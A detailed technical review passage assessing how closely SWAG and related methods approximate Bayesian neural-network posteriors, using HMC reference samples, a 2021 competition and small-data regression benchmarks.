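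On forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, SWAG's prediction intervals were conservative. They contained 97.3% of the outcomes, compared with 79.0% for the low-rank method and 31.0% for the deep ensemble, but they were 87 units wide on average, about eight times SWAG's mean absolute error. Despite this high coverage, SWAG was poor at detecting unfamiliar data from Guangzhou, a city with a different climate. Its AUROC was 0.585, compared with 0.710 for the low-rank method.

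Weak detection does not prove that SWAG is far from the posterior, because nobody knows how the posterior itself would have scored on these inputs. A method can also detect well without being close to the posterior. The low-rank method had the highest AUROC of all the methods for recognising newborns, yet it gives probability one to a set of weights that has probability zero under the posterior of an ordinary network with a normal prior. Its weight matrices are products of two thin matrices, so they have limited rank, and matrices of limited rank occupy zero volume in the space of all matrices. The method approximates the posterior of a different model, whose prior is on the thin matrices.

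## Experiments that compare predictions with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

Benchmark scores don't show how close SWAG comes to the posterior, because nobody sampled the posterior in those experiments. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues sampled it for an image classifier and a text classifier by running HMC on 512 processors. They released the samples so that others could test methods that need less computation against them. The value of these comparisons depends on whether the samples follow the posterior, which critics dispute.

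### The reference samples

The image classifier was a ResNet-20, a small residual network, trained on the CIFAR photographs. The text classifier used an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

Izmailov and colleagues changed the usual training procedure to give the network a well-defined posterior. Batch normalisation makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a method that normalises each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that most image training uses, because the likelihood has no clear meaning when images are randomly altered. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, a number that divides evenly among the processors.

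They chose the length of each HMC path from the prior. Suppose the posterior were a normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction. Each weight would then swing back and forth like a pendulum, with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its starting momentum, which HMC draws at random, so the new sample is independent of the old one. The path length is therefore

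$$\tau=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2}$$

With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. This $\tau$ is a sensible guess because most weights had a spread close to the prior's, although a real posterior isn't a normal distribution of that kind.

The CIFAR-10 experiment ran three HMC chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The IMDB experiment kept 400 samples per chain. The averaged HMC predictions had higher accuracy and lower negative log-likelihood than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB.

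### How close other methods came

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of artificial corruption. Agreement and total variation measure how close each method's predictions are to HMC's. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum, and its cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate.

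| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
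| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% | 0.205 |

The HMC chains differ from each other by 0.074, so a method that uses less compute is unlikely to match HMC much more closely than that. A single SGD network differs from HMC by 0.190. Averaging 50 such networks removes about two-thirds of the excess over 0.074, and the best stochastic-gradient sampler removes nearly four-fifths. Deep ensembles, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, are about as close to HMC as plain SGLD is.

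Izmailov and colleagues included SWAG only in some small regression tasks, so it is absent from this table. SWAG would probably be closer to HMC than a single SGD network is, because it adds spread around a solution that SGD finds. But the table doesn't show how much closer, or whether SWAG would beat a deep ensemble. Mean-field variational inference also uses a single normal distribution, and it gets almost halfway from the SGD network to the level of an HMC chain. But it fits that distribution differently and ignores correlations between weights, so its score can't substitute for SWAG's.

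Researchers have also used HMC as a reference on other kinds of images. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) compares it with variational inference, last-layer Laplace, dropout and deep ensembles.

### SWAG and its relatives against the same samples

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-20 networks with a range of methods. They measured the total variation between each method's predictions and those of the released HMC samples, on clean CIFAR-10 images and at three levels of corruption.

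A single SWAG run came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did, and MultiSWAG came closer still. Only an ensemble built with iVON, a variational method that learns a variance for every weight during training, came closer than MultiSWAG. A single ordinary network was farthest from HMC, and a last-layer Laplace approximation was only slightly closer.

This is the best direct evidence that SWAG's spread moves predictions towards the posterior. The result is somewhat surprising because in several benchmark experiments most of the gain came from separate training runs and little from sampling around each one. Lower overall confidence may partly explain it. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles make more confident predictions than HMC, and any extra spread tends to lower confidence. If HMC gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and an ensemble gives it 90%, a method that lowers confidence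 on every image and gives this one 80% halves the total variation, even if it can't identify which images are more uncertain. Seligmann and colleagues warn that similar predictions don't support firm conclusions about the distribution over weights.

MultiSWA, which averages the weights within each run without sampling, did less well. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) compared MultiSWA with a deep ensemble and an ensemble of dropout networks, which switch off random units during both training and prediction. Each ensemble had 50 members.

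| Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 agreement | CIFAR-100 total variation | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | – | – | 0.059 | – | – | 0.131 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 0.100 | 0.028 | 71.4% | 0.298 | 0.157 |
| MultiSWA | 92.3% | 0.116 | 0.051 | 70.3% | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| Dropout ensemble | 94.1% | 0.080 | 0.057 | 77.2% | 0.222 | 0.124 |

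MultiSWA was no closer to HMC than the plain ensemble, even though Balabanov and colleagues tried three learning rates and reported the one that came closest. That was the lowest rate, at which the weights move least. MultiSWA did worse than the plain ensemble on a small two-dimensional problem, where the HMC chains had converged in both weights and predictions. Together with the SWAG results, this suggests that the sampling step brings predictions closer to HMC and the averaging step doesn't, although no single experiment tests the two steps separately under the same settings.

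The dropout ensemble's lead should count for less, because Balabanov and colleagues tuned its dropout rate to match HMC, which a user without HMC samples couldn't do. The team may also have trained its networks on a different random subset of the images from the one used for the HMC samples, which would move all the methods' predictions slightly farther from HMC's.

On CIFAR-10, HMC has about twice the calibration error of a deep ensemble because it is underconfident. Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout ensemble towards HMC, which gave it nearly the same calibration error as HMC. On this dataset, the deep ensemble is the better choice for someone who wants stated confidence to match how often predictions are right, even though it approximates the posterior less well. On CIFAR-100, HMC has lower calibration error than the deep ensemble.

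### The 2021 competition

Entrants in a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, tried to match HMC predictions. The organisers ran HMC for several tasks and scored each entry by how closely it matched the HMC samples, not by its accuracy on the true labels.

Nikita Kotelevskii and Achille Thin took second place with a version of MultiSWAG. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the scores of the top three entries. MedMNIST is a collection of medical images, and UCI-Gap consists of regression tasks with a stretch of the training data removed. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance from HMC, which is smaller when the distributions are closer.

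| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | UCI-Gap distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Second: MultiSWAG with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Third: sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable with those for ResNet-20 because the competition used an AlexNet. The test may also have included corrupted images. The task's label in *SAE* (2022), which describes the third-placed method, suggests this.

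Of the three entries, MultiSWAG's predictions were the closest to HMC's on medical images and clearly the farthest on the regression tasks with a gap in the training data. This fits the theory, because predictions in a gap depend on combinations of weights that the training data don't constrain, and SGD iterates barely move along those combinations. In an anchored ensemble, each network trains with a penalty that pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior, so unconstrained weights end up with the prior's spread. The anchored ensemble did better than MultiSWAG on UCI-Gap, but the three entries differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

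The second-placed entry also departed from standard MultiSWAG by collecting its iterates with SGLD, so some of the spread came from SGLD's added noise. Seligmann and colleagues caution that competition entries are often tuned so heavily to the tasks that one can learn little from them about the underlying methods in general.

All the winning entries covered several basins. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' report, interprets this as evidence that representing several modes is important. Seligmann and colleagues' experiments complicate that interpretation, because a SWAG distribution in one basin beat an ensemble of separate networks. Combining SWAG with ensembling gave their best results.

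### What a single normal distribution leaves out

Izmailov and colleagues also looked at the shape of the region that one HMC chain explores. They took three ResNet-20 samples from the same chain, 50 iterations apart, and computed the posterior density over the plane through them. Each sample sat on its own peak, with lower density in between.

No normal distribution can have this shape, because its log density along any straight line is a downward-curving parabola. The density halfway between two points is therefore always higher than at the less probable of the two. If a single normal distribution described the chain's region, the plane would show one peak somewhere among the samples. It does not, so widening SWAG's distribution or improving its covariance matrix would not be enough to reproduce the posterior.

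The peaks are probably connected outside the plane. Izmailov and colleagues infer this because an HMC chain is very unlikely to jump across a deep valley. They picture a large, winding region in which networks make different predictions. For some test images, the samples of one chain moved back and forth between giving the correct label a probability near one and a probability near zero. SWAG covers a rounded patch of such a region, around the point where one training run ended.

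Permutation symmetry prevents a more direct check of SWAG, which would compare its mean and covariance with those of the HMC weights. Swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions, so a layer of 512 units has $512!$ equivalent arrangements. Under the standard prior, the exact posterior gives all of them the same probability. In a simple fully connected network, every hidden unit in a layer therefore has the same average weights, and a network built from those averages is useless for prediction.

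In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2023) measured the effect of permutation symmetry on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew 1,000 HMC samples, whose combined predictions were 98.4% accurate, and fitted an independent normal distribution to each weight. The combined predictions of networks drawn from these distributions were only 11% accurate, about the same as guessing. They then reordered the hidden units of every sample to match one reference sample as closely as possible and fitted the distributions again. Accuracy rose to 82%, but the total variation distance between the new predictions and the original HMC predictions was still 0.66.

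The same procedure worked much better on a deep ensemble of five networks, where the aligned fit was 97.7% accurate and had a total variation of 0.05. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the algorithm aligns HMC samples poorly because the samples have different losses. Another possible reason is that HMC samples aren't normally distributed even after alignment. The fit also ignored correlations, so it was cruder than SWAG's. SWAG's own iterates don't need aligning, because consecutive iterates of one run keep their units in the same order. But SWAG's weights must be aligned with HMC's before the two can be usefully compared, and so far researchers have mostly compared predictions.

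### Have the chains converged?

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every predicted probability on the test set. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. With three chains, 1.1 in their version of the statistic corresponds to about 1.04 in the version with a square root. This is stricter than the old threshold of 1.1 but looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. Most weights also had low values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in some directions.

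Seligmann and colleagues note that critics have faulted the samples for low agreement between the chains' predictions. The total variation of 0.074 partly supports this criticism. Finite samples alone would produce some difference. If an image split the sampled networks evenly, with half certain of one class and half certain of another, averages over 240 and 480 independent samples would typically differ by about 0.03. The networks disagree far less on most images, yet the average difference is more than twice as large. Either successive samples are correlated, or the chains cover somewhat different regions, or both.

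A more basic objection is that the chains should be tested for mixing in weights rather than in predictions, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. Simple functions occupy a vastly larger volume of weight space than complicated ones, so a correct sampler should spend most of its time in the large basins that contain them. If all the chains spent too much time in small basins, they could make similar predictions and pass the R-hat test while being wrong in the same way. On this view, the large R-hat values for some weights are the most important result, and the poor results on corrupted images are a symptom of bad sampling.

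I think this objection is half right.

Chains don't have to mix in every weight to give the right predictions. A chain that stays in one of the many equivalent arrangements of hidden units will have a large R-hat for some weights but can still sample the right functions. A chain that moves freely between basins won't favour the small ones, because the accept-or-reject step balances the moves between any two regions and so gives each basin the correct share of time. The objection therefore holds only if there are basins that the chains rarely leave or never find. Large R-hat values are consistent with such basins, and no diagnostic in the paper rules them out.

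HMC's poor results on corrupted images are only weak evidence that its chains mixed poorly. HMC did better than both ordinary training and deep ensembles on clean test images, and Bayesian averaging isn't guaranteed to do well when the test data differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues report no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but accept that the weights did not mix perfectly. A small difference between two less compute-intensive methods in their total variation distance from HMC should therefore be given little weight, but the large gap between a single SGD network and all the other methods is probably real.

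### Training with data augmentation

The reference also describes a kind of training that few people use. Earlier researchers had reported that Bayesian networks predict badly unless one sharpens the posterior by raising its density to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation. Using the earlier researchers' own stochastic-gradient sampler on CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation, they got these accuracies:

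| | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |

Their explanation is that augmentation in effect shows the network more data than the likelihood counts, so the ordinary posterior is too wide. Image classifiers normally train with both augmentation and batch normalisation. The HMC samples provide no reference for SWAG in that setting, and it isn't obvious which posterior HMC should sample to provide one.

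### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

On CIFAR-10-C, HMC was 70.9% accurate, about the same as one SGD network and well below the deep ensemble (77.0%) and SGLD (78.8%). Under heavy corruption, even the single network did better than HMC. Balabanov and colleagues found the same pattern with the released samples. Averaged over the corruptions, HMC had an NLL of 0.879, compared with 0.690 for MultiSWA and 0.647 for a deep ensemble.

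Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect on handwritten digits with added noise. At one high noise level, an SGD network was nearly 60% accurate and a single HMC sample about 20%. Each HMC sample fits the data less well than an SGD solution. Averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.001, which concentrates the samples near the best-fitting networks, made HMC perform about as well as SGD.

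A plausible explanation is that the training data leave some weights unconstrained. Some pixels at the edge of the digit images are black in every training example, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss. Under the posterior, those weights keep the full spread of the prior, and they feed random signals into the network when noise makes the pixels nonzero. During SGD, weight decay shrinks the same weights towards zero, so they are also small in SWAG. SWAG therefore misses the posterior's spread in these directions, which makes it a worse approximation of the posterior but would make its predictions less sensitive to this noise.

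Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian method's good performance on corrupted images may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly. MultiSWAG's good scores on heavily blurred images are therefore not evidence that it resembles HMC. Similarly, in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, SWAG clearly outperformed IVON on the most corrupted images, although an ensemble built with an earlier version of IVON had come closer to HMC in the competition.

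HMC is slightly better than deep ensembles and MultiSWA at detecting images of unfamiliar classes. Balabanov and colleagues used the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC was 0.853 for HMC, 0.837 for the deep ensemble and 0.830 for MultiSWA. In a similar test by Izmailov and colleagues, a purpose-built detector reached 0.882, ahead of HMC at 0.857.

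## Experiments on small datasets

Small regression problems avoid some of the difficulties of the image experiments. HMC needs far less computation on them, and researchers who generate the data themselves know the true function and can check whether a method's intervals contain it. The choice of method also matters more on small datasets, because the posterior is widest when data are scarce. In theory, the spread of SGD iterates hardly depends on the number of training examples, so SWAG should often underestimate uncertainty on these datasets. Experiments have found such underestimates, but also large overestimates.

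### Four regressions with a known function

Staber and Da Veiga compared 14 algorithms on four synthetic problems. Besides HMC and SWAG, they tested nine stochastic-gradient samplers, a Laplace approximation, dropout and deep ensembles of 200 networks. The four problems were:

1. A smooth wave, with training and test inputs from the same range.
2. A cubic curve with no training data between −1 and 1.
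3. A second wave, with 80 training points on either side of a gap and only two inside it.
4. The output of a random neural network, with 120 training points in three clusters and test inputs that extend well beyond them.

The experiments used 500 generated training sets per problem to measure marginal coverage, which averages over training sets as well as test points. The networks had between 2,651 and 20,501 weights and a standard normal prior. SWAG started from a trained MAP network and collected iterates at one of ten step sizes. For each method, the table gives the coverage closest to the 95% target at any step size, and the accuracy at that step size. Accuracy is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the test values that the predictions explain.

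| Problem | SWAG coverage | SWAG $R^2$ | Deep ensemble coverage | Deep ensemble $R^2$ | SGHMC coverage | SGHMC $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wave | 20% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.99 | 99% | 0.96 |
| 2. Cubic with gap | 27% | 0.997 | 96% | 0.997 | 96% | 0.99 |
| 3. Wave with gap | 75% | 0.54 | 94% | 0.93 | 84% | 0.79 |
| 4. Random network | 54% | 0.86 | 41% | 0.42 | 66% | −1.58 |

On the first two problems, SWAG's predictions were as accurate as the ensemble's, but its intervals missed most of the true values. Even this coverage is better than a user could expect, because the step size was chosen using the true coverage, which a user wouldn't know. At the step size with the best accuracy on the first problem, SWAG's intervals covered 3% of the test values and the ensemble's covered 88%.

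The 95% intervals seem to leave out the noise term, which would explain why they miss so often even though the predictions are so accurate. On the first problem, if the test values had included the stated noise, $R^2$ could not have exceeded about 0.96, so a value of 0.99 implies that they had no noise. Intervals that included the noise would then have covered nearly all of them. The experiment therefore isolates epistemic uncertainty, the part that SWAG is supposed to add to an ordinary network.

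If the prediction errors are roughly normal, coverage of 20% means that SWAG's standard deviation was about an eighth of the correct value, and 3% means about a fiftieth. The step sizes spanned a factor of 100. The standard deviation of the iterates grows with the square root of the step size, so it should change by at most a factor of ten, which is consistent with the sevenfold difference between these two standard deviations. By the same rule, reaching 95% coverage would take a step size about 60 times higher than the one that gave 20%, and training might fail at that step size. On the third problem, the paper lists SWAG's best $R^2$ as "nan", the marker for a failed calculation, so some runs had probably already failed at the step sizes tested.

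The Laplace approximation made the opposite error on the first problem. It was as accurate as SWAG, but its intervals covered 99% of the test values, which Staber and Da Veiga interpret as overestimated uncertainty.

### Close to HMC but with poor coverage

Staber and Da Veiga also measured each method's maximum mean discrepancy from an HMC reference of three chains, each run for 200 iterations with the first half discarded. Deep ensembles came closest to HMC overall, both in the weights and in the functions that the networks compute. One likely reason is that each network in the ensemble started from its own draw from the prior, a standard normal distribution, so weights that the data hardly constrain could keep much of the prior's spread. SWAG's iterates, by contrast, all started from the same MAP network.

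SWAG came close to HMC in one case, the first problem, where it was among the three methods whose functions were closest to HMC's. The other two were deep ensembles and a version of SGLD that reduces the noise from batches. However, SWAG's coverage on this problem never exceeded 20%.

The two results are compatible because the discrepancy is an absolute distance, while coverage depends on a ratio. Suppose HMC's and SWAG's predictions for some input have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.006. The difference of 0.044 is tiny compared with the wave, which spans about three units, but SWAG's interval is about eight times too narrow. Where the data are dense, HMC's spread is small, so any method with an accurate mean will look close to it. On this problem, SWAG matched HMC's average prediction much better than its uncertainty.

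Staber and Da Veiga don't report HMC's coverage, so HMC might have missed the 95% target too. This seems unlikely on the first problem, because the deep ensemble was close to HMC and reached the target. It is quite possible on the harder problems. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, HMC's coverage was only 86% even when the prior suited the data.

The kernelised Stein discrepancy gave misleading results for SWAG here. It compares samples with the posterior using only the gradient of the log posterior, which is easy to compute, so it needs no HMC reference. On the first problem, SWAG had some of the lowest discrepancies of all the methods despite its poor coverage, and the Laplace approximation had by far the highest. Staber and Da Veiga point to a known weakness that may explain this. The discrepancy hardly changes when samples give the wrong share of probability to separate regions of the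 posterior, so samples from only one region can score well.

### Benchmark datasets with random test splits

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with SWAG on five regression benchmarks from the public UCI repository. The datasets cover concrete strength, yacht design, naval engines, Boston house prices and the energy efficiency of buildings, and contain between about 300 and 12,000 examples each. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted both a mean and a noise level for each input. For each dataset, they averaged the results over 20 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data.

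HMC did as well as or better than every other method in nearly all of these comparisons. The exception was the Boston dataset, where SWAG had a slightly lower average error but HMC had a significantly better log-likelihood. SWAG's point predictions there were about as accurate as HMC's, but its predicted probabilities fit the data less well.

Izmailov and colleagues tuned HMC on a separate split of the data but took SWAG's scores from a 2019 paper, whose researchers had tuned the learning rate and weight decay by hand. Each Boston test set contains only about 50 houses, and SWAG's error had a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 0.98 across splits. A slight difference in average error is therefore weak evidence that either method is better. Izmailov and colleagues also ran only one HMC chain, with 90 iterations after burn-in, so they could not check whether separate chains agreed.

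The 2019 paper also measured the coverage of 95% intervals on the same datasets, and SWAG did far better than on the synthetic problems:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Concrete | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Energy | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Naval | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| Yacht | 89.5% | 89.8% |

The ordinary network accounts for most of this good coverage. The intervals include the noise that the network predicts, and on four of the five datasets that noise gave almost the same coverage without any uncertainty about the weights. SWAG made a substantial difference only on Concrete. Coverage on such a benchmark can thus be good even if it falls to 20% when the noise is left out. SWAG's intervals were adequate on most of these datasets for someone who only needs intervals for more data of the same kind, but they are poor evidence that SWAG represents uncertainty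 about the weights well.

### Between and beyond the training points

A random split places the test points among the training points, so average scores barely measure performance on inputs in a gap in the data or outside its range. The synthetic problems of Staber and Da Veiga include such inputs. The coverage figures combine them with ordinary inputs, but simple arithmetic can partly separate the two.

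On the cubic problem, a quarter of the test inputs fall in the gap, so a method that failed only there would still cover 75%. SWAG covered 27% of all test inputs, and therefore at most 36% of those outside the gap. Its intervals were too narrow even where it had plenty of training data nearby.

SWAG's result on the fourth problem is more favourable. It covered 54% of the test inputs, only about 35% of which lie inside the three clusters. Even if SWAG covered all of those, it must also have covered at least 28% of the inputs between and beyond the clusters. It had better coverage and accuracy than the deep ensemble, but no method combined good coverage with good predictions on this problem. One stochastic-gradient sampler reached 95.7% coverage, but its $R^2$ was about −21,000, so its predictions were useless and its intervals enormous.

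Izmailov and colleagues ran two HMC chains on a very similar problem, also with 120 points in three clusters, but with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The two chains gave almost identical predictions. Their uncertainty was low near the data and high elsewhere, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the mean. A good approximation should reproduce this behaviour.

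Wilson and Izmailov had used another version of this problem, with a smaller network, in the paper that introduced MultiSWAG. Their HMC reference was unusually good, with ten chains and R-hat values for the predictions within about 0.01 of 1, much better than for the image classifier. But they compared HMC only with a deep ensemble of 50 networks and with mean-field variational inference, and they argue that the deep ensemble was the better approximation. The experiment is often relevant to arguments for MultiSWAG because it supports using several training runs, but it doesn't test SWAG or MultiSWAG against HMC.

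In that experiment, Wilson and Izmailov also gave HMC a prior variance of 0.1 but the ensemble a prior variance of 100, because the ensemble otherwise converged to degenerate solutions. The ensemble's closeness to HMC therefore cannot come from treating the same prior faithfully.

There is some direct evidence that SWAG's uncertainty grows away from the data. The 2019 paper that supplied its UCI scores tested SWAG on 400 points in three clusters, and its intervals widened between and outside the clusters. They resembled those of a sampler that, like SWAG, was restricted to the main directions in which the SGD iterates had moved. The 2021 competition did use HMC as the reference, and MultiSWAG was the least accurate of its top three entries on regression tasks with a gap. So SWAG can become less certain in the right places, but nobody has shown that its uncertainty grows by the right amount.

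### Far too much spread with 30 examples

*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* found the opposite failure. It compared SWAG with deep ensembles and four other methods on one synthetic and four real datasets, using 50 random training sets of each size. All networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and predicted a mean and a noise level. The table shows the results on the synthetic data, which have eight input variables. A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better, and the intervals have a target coverage of 90%.

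| Training examples | Usable SWAG runs | SWAG CRPS | Ensemble CRPS | SWAG coverage | Ensemble coverage | SWAG interval width | Ensemble interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 1.399 | 0.223 | 91.5% | 59.5% | 7.98 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 88% | 1.287 | 0.206 | 89.3% | 58.3% | 5.83 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.424 | 0.194 | 92.2% | 58.3% | 2.92 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.190 | 0.186 | 79.6% | 59.9% | 0.96 | 0.53 |
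| 500 | 100% | 0.175 | 0.170 | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With 30 examples, SWAG's coverage was almost perfect, but only because its intervals were far too wide, at more than 12 times the width of the ensemble's. With 500 examples and the same settings, SWAG's intervals were too narrow. It scored nearly as well as the ensemble, and both were badly overconfident.

Artificially inflated variance, the paper's explanation for SWAG's poor scores, can't fully account for them. A normal forecast with a 90% interval of width 7.98 has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and would have a CRPS of only about 0.57 if it were always centred on the outcome. The actual score was 1.399, so SWAG's mean predictions must have been poor as well. The size of the scores suggests that the outcomes were rescaled to have a variance of 1. In that case, a forecast that ignored the inputs would score about 0.56, much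 better than SWAG.

Some very bad runs probably raise these averages a lot. With 50 examples, the standard deviation of SWAG's CRPS across training sets was 2.553, about twice its mean, so a typical run did better than the mean. But the averages exclude the runs that failed completely, which makes SWAG look more reliable than it was.

SWAG's intervals were narrowest at 500 examples and covered only 55.6%, which conflicts with the paper's explanation that excessive spread raised SWAG's negative log-likelihood at that size. The negative log-likelihood listed for 500 examples, 2.18 with a standard deviation of 1.14, is identical to the one for 30 examples, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

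Results on the real datasets varied a good deal:

| Dataset | SWAG CRPS, 30 examples | Ensemble CRPS, 30 examples | Largest training size | SWAG CRPS, largest size | Ensemble CRPS, largest size | SWAG coverage, 30 examples | SWAG coverage, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.261 | 0.212 | 200 | 0.351 | 0.090 | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| Concrete | 0.772 | 0.477 | 500 | 0.413 | 0.416 | 90.4% | 50.8% |
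| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 1.551 | 0.608 | 500 | 0.277 | 0.537 | 86.1% | 74.3% |
| Yacht | 1.699 | 0.254 | 100 | 0.804 | 0.122 | 86.4% | 94.2% |

With 30 training examples, SWAG scored much worse than the ensemble on every dataset. It caught up on Concrete by 50 examples, but on Energy its score was still about four times the ensemble's with 200. Its coverage on Concrete and the robot-arm data fell as the training sets grew, which also happened on the synthetic data.

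SWAG's clear win on the robot-arm data reflects the ensemble's weakness more than SWAG's strength. *A Tale of Two Variances*, a companion paper by the same team (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that ensembles are unstable on this dataset at 500 examples. Their average CRPS was 0.53, but fell to 0.23 with 1,000 examples. Zhan and colleagues trace much of this kind of instability to training a network to predict its own noise level, because changing that part of the loss largely removed the instability in single networks.

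The companion paper left SWAG out of its main analysis because too many runs on small training sets collected too few iterates. The training set size at which every run became usable ranged from 50 examples for electricity use in a Moroccan city to 500 for bicycle hire in Seoul. On one artificial dataset, some runs failed at every size up to 2,000.

Neither paper ran HMC, so SWAG's predictions are known to be too spread out only relative to the test data, not relative to the exact posterior. With thousands of weights and 30 training examples, the exact posterior could also be very wide, depending on the prior. SWAG's poor average predictions are stronger evidence that something went wrong than its wide intervals.

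### What determines the amount of spread

The learning rate and the starting point explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Staber and Da Veiga started SWAG from a converged network and then took very small steps, so the iterates stayed close to it. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* used SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, which in the theory gives the same spread as a rate of 0.1 without momentum. SWAG may also have begun recording while the weights were still drifting towards a solution, which would inflate its variance.

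SWAG's intervals became 19 times narrower between 30 examples and 500, which also doesn't look like the narrowing of a posterior. If the posterior variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, the epistemic part of an interval should become only about four times narrower. In the theory, the spread of settled iterates would hardly have changed, so the wide intervals at 30 examples probably came from runs that had not settled.

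The paper blames weak and noisy gradients, but gradients that were too strong may also have contributed. The networks predicted their own noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is

$$-\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

When a network can fit 30 examples almost perfectly, it lowers $\sigma^2$ towards the minimum that the software allows, which was 0.001 here. Any remaining error then affects the gradient a thousand times as much as it would at $\sigma^2=1$. For a weight that shifts the prediction directly, the curvature $h$ is about 1,000, so a learning rate $r$ of 0.01 gives $rh=10$. Training is stable only when $rh$ is below 2, or below 3.8 with this momentum. The ordinary networks in the same study did lower their predicted variance almost to zero, but they trained with Adam, which limits the effect of large gradients by rescaling each step by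 the size of recent ones. SWAG trained with SGD, which does not rescale its steps in this way.

Batch size matters more on a small dataset because a single batch can contain much of the data. With 100 examples drawn without replacement, the noise variance of the gradient is nine times as high for batches of 10 as for batches of 50, so the iterates spread three times as widely. Izmailov and colleagues used the whole training set as one batch for ordinary SGD on the UCI datasets. This is reasonable for training a single network, but it would leave almost no spread for SWAG to measure. The 2019 SWAG runs instead divided each dataset into about ten batches.

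A run can also record many iterates but few independent positions. With 30 examples in batches of 10, an epoch has three steps. In the one-weight model with a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight takes about 100 steps, or 33 epochs, to become mostly independent of its earlier position. Recording one iterate per epoch for 200 epochs therefore gives only about six nearly independent positions. *Unstable Rankings* counted a run as usable if it had at least two iterates and the loss had remained a valid number. A variance estimated from two independent draws can easily be a hundredth of the true value or several times the true value, whereas an estimate from 20 independent draws is usually between 0.5 and 1.7 times the true value.

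The prior matters most when data are scarce, and training settings can change it unintentionally. Most of the other methods in *Unstable Rankings* used a weight decay of 0.00001. With a loss averaged over the examples, that implies a prior standard deviation for each weight of about 58 at 30 examples and 14 at 500. If SWAG used the same value, almost nothing held its weights near zero. HMC with such a prior would also give very wide predictions. Izmailov and colleagues tuned the prior variance for HMC and chose 0.1 for four of the five UCI datasets. A fair comparison between SWAG and HMC requires matching priors, which the published small-data comparisons have not always used.

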